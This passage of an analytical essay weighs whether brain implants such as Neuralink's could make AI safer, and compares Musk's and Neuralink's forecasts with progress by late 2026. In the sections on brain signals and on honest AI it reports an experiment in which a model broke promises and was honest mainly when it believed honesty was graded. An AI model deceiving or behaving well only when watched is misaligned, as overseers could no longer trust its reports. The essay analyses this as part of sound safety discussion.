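The best reply on Musk's behalf is that brain signals could be richer as well as faster. Developers train language models partly on human ratings of their answers. *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that these ratings capture only part of how people value things, and proposes training AI models on recordings of brain activity. The 2021 forum post on using implants to get more data calls this use "alignment aid" and distinguishes it from merging with AI. For example, an AI might show a person several possible outcomes and read from the implant how desirable each one seemed.

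This could help an AI that misunderstands people, but it isn't clear which signals would count as a person's values. niplav doubts that the brain keeps its final goals separate from its plans and habits in a form that an AI could use. Jiang points out that software might detect an emotion or a preference before the person is willing to express it. The brain of a smoker who is trying to quit may still signal a strong desire for a cigarette, and an AI that acted on that signal would go against the smoker's decision.

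Another doubt is whether AI lacks information about human values. In the forum discussion *Brain computer interfaces and brain organoids in AI*, niplav rejects the idea that alignment is difficult because AI would struggle to understand those values. The o3 experiment supports this objection, at least for a value as simple as keeping a promise.

Implants might also improve supervision. Someone with an implant might follow an AI's reasoning as it happened and catch a bad plan early, or have more working memory for checking it. niplav accepts this but replies that a person at a keyboard can do the same checks, only more slowly. If implants make supervisors twice as effective and AI then becomes twice as capable, the advantage is gone. Musk's factor of a thousand would last longer than a factor of two, but only if people's judgement sped up along with their output, because a supervisor has to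 understand a plan before approving it, and sending the approval takes hardly any time. People trying to make AI more powerful could also buy the implants.

Musk claims only that the implant may help, and some researchers have thought the possibility worth exploring. *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023* describes a two-hour session whose participants listed ways that neurotechnology might help with alignment and prioritised them by impact, feasibility, timeline and cost. After collecting the arguments, niplav, who is neither a neuroscientist nor an alignment researcher, raised their estimate of the value of such work by about half, but still preferred other research, such as studying what goes on inside AI systems. That seems about right, because a faster or richer link could make a well-meaning AI more useful and help it avoid some mistakes, but this falls far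 short of protecting people from an AI that doesn't mean well.

### Other people's reasons for merging

Altman's argument for merging concerns conflict more than data rates. He wrote in 2017 that two species will come into conflict if both want to be dominant and only one can be. He called a merge "probably our best-case scenario" because it would put everyone on one team, whose members cared about each other's well-being. This argument gets closer to the danger than Musk's does because it concerns AI's goals. But it doesn't explain how a connection would bring about the result Altman hopes for, since people can communicate well and still go to war. His merge also doesn't require surgery, since one form he suggests is people becoming close friends with a chatbot.

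The Nation (2026) contrasts that post with Altman's May 2026 statement that OpenAI wants to build tools that "augment and elevate people" rather than entities that replace them. The magazine takes the post as a sign that he didn't expect humanity to last long in its present form.

Altman has co-founded a new laboratory in the field, Merge Labs, in a personal capacity, and OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) announced in January that OpenAI was backing it. Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans And Machines* reports that Merge Labs raised $252 million. Its founders want to detect brain activity with ultrasound, which reaches much deeper than Neuralink's threads, and to add proteins to neurons so that the ultrasound picks up a clearer signal. They haven't said how the proteins would get into the brain, and most of the technology doesn't yet exist in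 a usable form. Alex Blania, another co-founder, told Core Memory that a device of this kind is as important as human-level AI because it would make AI meaningful to people and widen their experience of the world. This is close to Musk's argument about relevance, but it doesn't involve AI becoming bored with people.

OpenAI's reasons are convenience and capability, and it doesn't claim that the device would make AI safer. It expects AI to interpret users' intent from "limited and noisy signals". This would speed up communication partly because the AI would fill in what the user didn't send. A misaligned AI could fill it in wrongly, and the user might not notice.

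Naomi Bashkansky left OpenAI in July 2026 for a company called Conduit. In *Why I'm leaving OpenAI to build telepathy*, Bashkansky (2026) imagines wearing a headband that turns vague reactions, such as confusion over the labels on a chart, into written instructions for an AI agent. In one scene, she thinks briefly about a lunch appointment while making coffee, and the agent updates a chart she might want to show her guest. She likes this future because it keeps a human in the loop, but in this scene the agent chooses the task based on a passing thought, and she finds out afterwards.

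Other supporters see merging as a way for people to keep up. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* argues that it is hard to imagine people keeping their collective grasp on the world without new technologies, including a faster merging of people and machines. Sceptics sometimes cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* against Neuralink's safety case, but niplav points out that the chapter they rely on is about whether brain implants could produce superintelligence, and doesn't specifically address whether the result would be aligned. niplav instead complains that nobody has published a clear account of what merging would involve, so Neuralink rests on a vision with "no clearly articulated path to success".

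Musk has sounded less attached to human control lately. According to SmokingJoe's *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), a forum summary of a July interview with The Economist, he doubted that people would still be in control in ten years and compared the coming gap in intelligence to the one between people and chimpanzees. In October he returned to his old warning that humanity might turn out to be a "biological bootloader" for machine intelligence, like the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main one. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence Could Mean Success* (2026), he now thinks humanity's success could include spreading superintelligence beyond Earth, though he remains concerned about safety. Altman had used the same phrase in 2017 for the outcome that a successful merge would avoid.

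### An AI that doesn't lie

When Fridman asks how to build a superintelligence without hurting humanity, Musk says the most important thing is "adherence to truth". He argues that developers should never train an AI to lie, even with good intentions, and that the AI that wins the race should be as truth-seeking as possible. He doesn't mention Neuralink in this answer, and his proposal doesn't require an implant.

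Musk supports this with three examples. Google's Gemini had drawn the American Founding Fathers as a group of diverse women, and Musk imagines an all-powerful AI that treats diversity as a requirement and executes people who don't fit. Some chatbots had rated misgendering Caitlyn Jenner as worse than nuclear war, and he imagines an AI that kills everyone so that misgendering can't happen. He also cites HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which had orders to take the astronauts to a monolith without letting them know about it. On Musk's reading, HAL resolved the conflict by killing them and delivering the bodies.

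Only the last of these is really about lying. In the first two, the imagined disaster comes from an AI that pursues one goal without limit, which it could do without believing anything false. Fridman makes roughly this point when he says that an objective will almost always have unintended consequences unless people design it very carefully. He also objects that truth isn't easy to establish and that people build their biases into AI in every direction. Musk answers that developers can aim for the truth as physicists do, by reducing error and admitting what error remains. He says xAI uses AI to judge whether its training data is likely to be correct.

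Avoiding deliberate training in dishonesty wouldn't be enough either. In the o3 experiment, the late snapshot came from a training run aimed at capabilities, and it broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before the researchers added any documents, without needing to be told to deceive. But the rate fell to 9% when the model believed that the grader rewarded honesty, which supports Musk's point that what developers reward matters. However, the model's honesty seems to have depended on what it thought would earn a reward, so the result is less reassuring for situations where its behavior isn't being graded.

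An honest AI would still be very valuable for safety, because people could ask it in ordinary conversation what it planned to do and believe the answer. A supervisor needs this kind of information about the AI. The implant is supposed to give AI more information about people instead. Neither the implant nor honesty determines what the AI should want. Musk hopes it will share his interest in understanding the universe, but a system could be curious and truthful without caring what happens to people.

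Honesty at one company also wouldn't bind the others. Musk tells Fridman that if xAI built superintelligence first, its rivals would be no more than about a year behind. He addresses this problem more directly in his July 2026 interview, where, according to the forum summary, he proposes that competing laboratories examine each other's most advanced models for a week or two before release. He expects rivals to keep each other honest about safety, and thinks their findings could show when a government needs to step in.

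## The dates Musk and Neuralink gave, and what had happened by December 2026

An implant meant to keep people relevant beside superintelligent AI has to be in wide use before that AI arrives. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Musk and Seo gave dates for several steps towards wide use, nearly always with a hedge. The table counts Musk's due dates from August 2024, when the episode was published.

| Forecast | Hedge | Due | By December 2026 |
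|---|---|---|---|
| Musk: ten patients in total | "we're hoping to do 10" | End of 2024 | Missed, reached by September 2025 |
| Seo: 3,000 to 6,000 channels | "hopefully 3000, if not 6,000" | End of 2024 | Missed |
| Seo: 16,000 channels | "we want to get to even more" | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Musk: an implant user outperforms a professional gamer | "maybe within the next year or two" | August 2026 | Apparently missed |
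| Musk: 100, then 1,000 bits per second | "I don't know" | "In the years to come" | Best score 11.32 |
| Musk: a megabit per second | "Maybe", "might" | August 2029 | Far off course |
| Musk: an implant for Fridman | "Probably less than 10 years" | August 2034 | Not yet due |
| Musk: people become a "futuristic cyborg" | "10, 15 years, that kind of thing" | 2034 to 2039 | Not yet due |
| Musk: hundreds of millions of users | Agrees when Fridman suggests it | About 2044 | Not yet due |

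### Patients and production

Musk said the number of patients would depend partly on how fast regulators gave approval. Neuralink had operated on two people when he spoke. In January 2025 he reported a third and said he hoped for 20 to 30 more that year. The company counted 12 patients by September 2025 and 21 in January 2026, close to the low end of that range. It reached the original target of ten at most about nine months late, a modest delay for a brain surgery trial.

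The pace doesn't seem to have picked up since. Neuralink added nine people in the four months to January 2026. In November it said the total was more than 30. If that means the low thirties, it added the next ten or so over ten months.

On the last day of 2025, Musk wrote that Neuralink would start high-volume production in 2026 and move to almost entirely automated surgery. But on 2 December 2026 Seo was advertising for a head of manufacturing, according to the trade site NeuraBC (zhangguanghua, 2026, *Elon Musk Says First Neuralink Blindsight Implant Is Coming Soon*). Seo also said that the waiting list had passed 10,000 people. Neuralink could be building implants faster than it uses them, since only trial participants can receive one in the United States. For patients, though, about one operation a month isn't high volume, and the waiting list suggests that a lack of demand isn't the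 reason.

### Channels, speed and games

Seo's targets for channels slipped further than Musk's target for patients. Seo told Fridman that Neuralink had "a pathway" from about 1,000 channels to at least 3,000 within five months. In June 2025 the company published a new roadmap that put 3,000 channels in 2026, 10,000 in 2027 and more than 25,000 in 2028. The 3,000-channel target had slipped by one to two years, and the 16,000-channel target by about two. In November 2026 Neuralink still said its system used the N1, the model Arbaugh received with 1,024 electrodes, though the latest version may have a different number of channels.

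Seo had spoken openly about the obstacles. More channels need narrower wires, and the wires are already two microns wide. The chip's power use can't grow in proportion to the number of channels, because of the heat. The densely packed joints between the threads and the electronics tend to break. The device also needs a seal that keeps the brain's fluids out of the electronics and the electronics' materials out of the brain. None of these problems sounds impossible to solve, but a delay in any one of them holds up the rest.

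Speed has grown even more slowly. Neuralink announced a cursor score of 9.51 bits per second for Arbaugh in July 2024, and its record in October 2026 was 11.32, a gain of 19% in 27 months. At that rate, the record would reach 100 bits per second in the mid-2050s. The growth rate since Arbaugh's first research session, when he scored 4.6, would bring that date forward to about 2033, but much of the early gain came from a new user learning a new device. To reach a megabit per second by August 2029, the record would have to double about every two months from now on.

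Extrapolating from a few record scores is crude, and a better decoder or a different kind of output could change the result. Seo thought it possible that participants would reach "15, 20 if not like a hundred" bits per second, and he saw no fundamental obstacle. Zheng and Meister's estimate of about ten bits per second for deliberate human behaviour suggests there may be one. Musk still makes the forecast but no longer attaches a number to it. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says Neuralink is ready to cure blindness*, published on 1 November 2026, quotes him saying that output will "vastly exceed" the fastest human rates "in a few years".

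Musk sounded surest of the gaming forecast, although he followed "We feel pretty confident" with "I think maybe". He reasoned that an implant user would react faster because the signal skips the nerves and muscles between the brain and the hand. That could save some time, but the player still has to see what is happening and decide what to do, and winning at most games takes more than quick reactions. Tom's Hardware reports that patients can now play World of Warcraft, which is a real achievement for someone who can't move their hands but a long way from beating a professional. Even Chapman, an engineer, scores about 50% higher on Webgrid with an ordinary mouse than the best implant user.

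### Blindsight

Neuralink's second product, Blindsight, is a planned implant for blind people. A camera on glasses films the scene, a processor turns the picture into a pattern of electrical pulses, and electrodes in the visual cortex deliver the pulses. Each pulse makes the person see a phosphene, a small spot of light like those that appear when someone presses on a closed eye. Because the implant bypasses the eyes and the optic nerves, it could help people who have lost both.

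It also matters to the argument about symbiosis, because Blindsight would write to the brain, as Musk's two-way link requires.

Seo's expectations in 2024 were fairly modest. The number and size of the phosphenes limit how much detail a user can see, so he thought software might at first just pick out the edges of objects so that people don't bump into them. Musk was more optimistic. He said that shaping the electric field between electrodes could make 10,000 of them work like a megapixel or more, and that the resolution might eventually exceed that of human eyes.

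Musk has also been optimistic about the date of the first vision implants. In June 2025 he said they would come in "the next six to 12 months". AI Shift News' *Neuralink Blindsight* noted in October 2026 that this period had ended without a published report of a human implant. By November Musk was calling the device "ready from an engineering standpoint" and "just waiting on regulatory approval", and on 3 December he said the first operation was close.

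zhangguanghua expects it before the end of 2026. That seems optimistic, since the same article reports that Neuralink has registered no vision trial on ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's register of clinical studies, and still needs approval to operate. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did name Blindsight a "breakthrough device" in September 2024, but the label only speeds up review. IBTimes UK's *'Superhuman Capabilities'* (2026) describes the implant's safety and effectiveness as unproven.

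Musk says Blindsight will let even people blind from birth see. Seo was more cautious, telling Fridman that in such people the other senses take over the unused visual cortex, so stimulating it would probably produce "a very, very different conscious experience" from ordinary sight. The first operation would show that the surgery is possible, but learning how much a person can make out would take longer.

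### The LINK trial

Neuralink's largest regulatory step so far came on 25 November 2026, when the company announced that the FDA had approved a trial called LINK. Neuralink describes it as the first pivotal trial of an implantable BCI in the United States. A pivotal trial is the larger study whose results support an application to sell a device. People with ALS may be eligible, although Silverman notes in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that a diagnosis alone doesn't guarantee a place.

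Seo explained to Fridman how a pivotal study differs from the early feasibility study that Arbaugh joined. A feasibility study is meant to test a device's safety and improve it, so the company can change the hardware and the surgery as it learns from each participant. A pivotal study is meant to show that the device works and is safe, with enough participants for the results to be statistically meaningful. This usually requires a settled design. If that holds for LINK, the first implant Neuralink sells may be close to the current one, with more channels in later models.

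The FDA has approved the trial but not the implant. Silverman stresses that the device is still investigational and that even a successful trial wouldn't automatically lead to permission to sell it. Neuralink would have to submit the results, and the FDA would have to judge whether the implant's benefits outweigh its risks for its intended users.

The announcement gave neither the number of participants nor a completion date. AiSeek's *Neuralink gains FDA approval for first pivotal brain‑computer implant trial* (2026) reports that follow-up will run to 24 months after implantation. If Neuralink finished all the operations by the end of 2027, which would be quick, the last follow-up would come at the end of 2029 and the FDA's decision some months later. The FDA might accept earlier follow-up results, which would bring the decision forward by about a year. It therefore seems a reasonable guess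 that sales to people with ALS would begin around 2029 or 2030.

Outside scientists still know little about how the first 30 or so participants have fared. On 1 December 2026 The Drey Dossier, a newsletter critical of the company, wrote that Neuralink had not yet produced the peer-reviewed paper on its human results that it promised in October 2025. It added that a trial in the United Arab Emirates had passed its estimated completion date without a public enrolment figure. Myle's *Neuralink's Brain Implant Turned Imagined Speech Into Audible Words* also described peer-reviewed data on the speech trial as pending. The newsletter is a weak source for a claim that something doesn't exist, but the two accounts agree. The FDA sees data that the public doesn't, so the results may have been checked, but other researchers can't examine the numbers people most need to judge the risk, such as infections,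 bleeds, failed devices and removals.

### When healthy people could have one

Musk says thousands of people would first have to use the device for years with minimal risk, and "perhaps at that point" Neuralink could consider aiming for augmentation, meaning implants for people without a medical need.

Asking for thousands of patients is sensible, because a complication that hasn't occurred in any of *n* patients could still have a true rate as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% level of confidence. Even if none of Neuralink's first 30 participants had suffered a particular complication, it could still affect one patient in ten. Ruling out a rate above one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 patients without a case. MacDougall's safety goal for the surgery implies bleeding in at most one patient in 10,000, and Neuralink would need about 30,000 patients to confirm that.

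The years of use are harder to speed up. Neuralink tests its implants in hot salt water, where every extra 10°C roughly doubles the rate of ageing. Seo said that some had lasted about two and a half years at 20°C above normal, equivalent to a decade. He conceded that salt water doesn't move like a brain or attack the device as living tissue does. Arbaugh has had a Neuralink implant longer than anyone else, at just under three years.

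If "thousands" means 2,000 people and "for years" means two years, Musk's condition would be met near the end of 2034, assuming the number of users doubled every year from about 30 now and reached 2,000 near the end of 2032. If the number tripled every year, the condition would be met in late 2032. Both rough estimates assume much faster growth than in 2026 and no serious safety problem. A trial in healthy volunteers would then have to follow, and regulators would probably accept less risk in people who aren't ill.

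So Musk's answer to Fridman, an implant in probably less than ten years, is just about possible under the condition he set. Fridman asked for 1,000 bits per second only after Musk gave this answer. Musk replied, "A thousand BPS, wow," but didn't say that speed would be ready within the ten years.

He made a similar forecast in a 2017 interview, when he said people without disabilities could use the technology in about eight to ten years, depending heavily on regulators and on how well it worked for people with disabilities. That meant sometime between 2025 and 2027. He also hoped to have a product for some severe brain injuries on the market in about four years. By December 2026 Neuralink had nothing on sale, and its most advanced trial was only starting to recruit people with ALS. In the 2024 interview, seven years after the first, the estimated wait for people without disabilities was still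 "probably less than 10" years.

Musk's plan to start augmentation with paralysed patients offers a way around the queue. It doesn't require a separate decision to treat healthy people, and it could show the value of augmentation years earlier. But it would reach thousands of people at first, far too few for his argument about collective human will.

The "futuristic cyborg" is even further away. Seo, who said that everything in this area was speculation, compared joining a mind to something else with the connection between the two halves of the brain. The halves feel like one person, and the bundle of nerve fibres between them has around 200 to 300 million connections. The lower figure is almost 200,000 times the number of electrodes in Arbaugh's implant, though nobody knows how many connections are necessary. Users would also have to accept replacement surgery as the hardware improved. In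 2024, Neuralink's method for removing an implant after scar tissue had formed was to cut the threads and leave them in the brain. Seo hoped to make upgrades easier with a two-part implant, whose computer a surgeon could swap in perhaps ten minutes without disturbing the threads.

### Whether that is soon enough

Musk has given dates for superintelligence elsewhere. In March 2024 he wrote on X that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, and smarter than all humans combined by 2029. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, he moved the first date to the end of 2026 or 2027, and the second to around 2030 or 2031. Both dates slipped by one or two years in just under two years, but they are still well before any date for widespread implants.

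Musk also hoped in the interview that Grok 3, a model from his company xAI, would be available by the end of 2024, "if we're lucky". It came out in February 2025. Software released a few weeks late can still reach millions of people on its first day, whereas each new Neuralink user needs an operation.

Other forecasters disagree widely about when AI will reach such abilities. In November 2026, Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave a provisional 65% chance that "minimal AGI" would arrive before 2028, according to the news site Digg. Legg uses the term for AI that can do the sorts of thinking people typically can, a much lower bar than Musk's superintelligence. In a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published the same month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave 2040 as his median estimate for full automation, but he also gave about a 20% chance that AI would improve so fast that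 it surpassed every human expert before 2029.

If Musk's dates are right, superintelligence will arrive while Neuralink is still selling its first implants to people with ALS, if it is selling any. Legg's forecast allows a little more time, because minimal AGI might take years to become superintelligence. Implants for healthy people would appear before superintelligence only if it arrives around Erdil's median date, and then by perhaps five years. Even in that case, Neuralink wouldn't have the hundreds of millions of users Musk expects until around 2044, after superintelligence. In July 2026 Musk doubted that people would still be in control in ten years, and healthy people might start to get implants only around 2036 if everything goes well.

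Fewer users might be enough for a safety benefit. If implants made people better at supervising AI, giving them to a few hundred researchers at the leading laboratories could make a difference. But these researchers are healthy, so under Musk's condition they would have to wait until thousands of patients had used the device for years. An AI company that didn't want to wait might find volunteers sooner, but the surgery would need regulators' permission, and today's implant would let them control a cursor only more slowly than they already can with a mouse.

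AI could also speed up Neuralink's work. It has already helped with decoding, and it might design better chips or plan operations. But it can't shorten a two-year follow-up, which is meant to show what happens to people over two years. A superintelligent AI might find a way around this, perhaps with a device that needs no surgery, but people would then be relying on the AI to design the link that was supposed to make AI safe.
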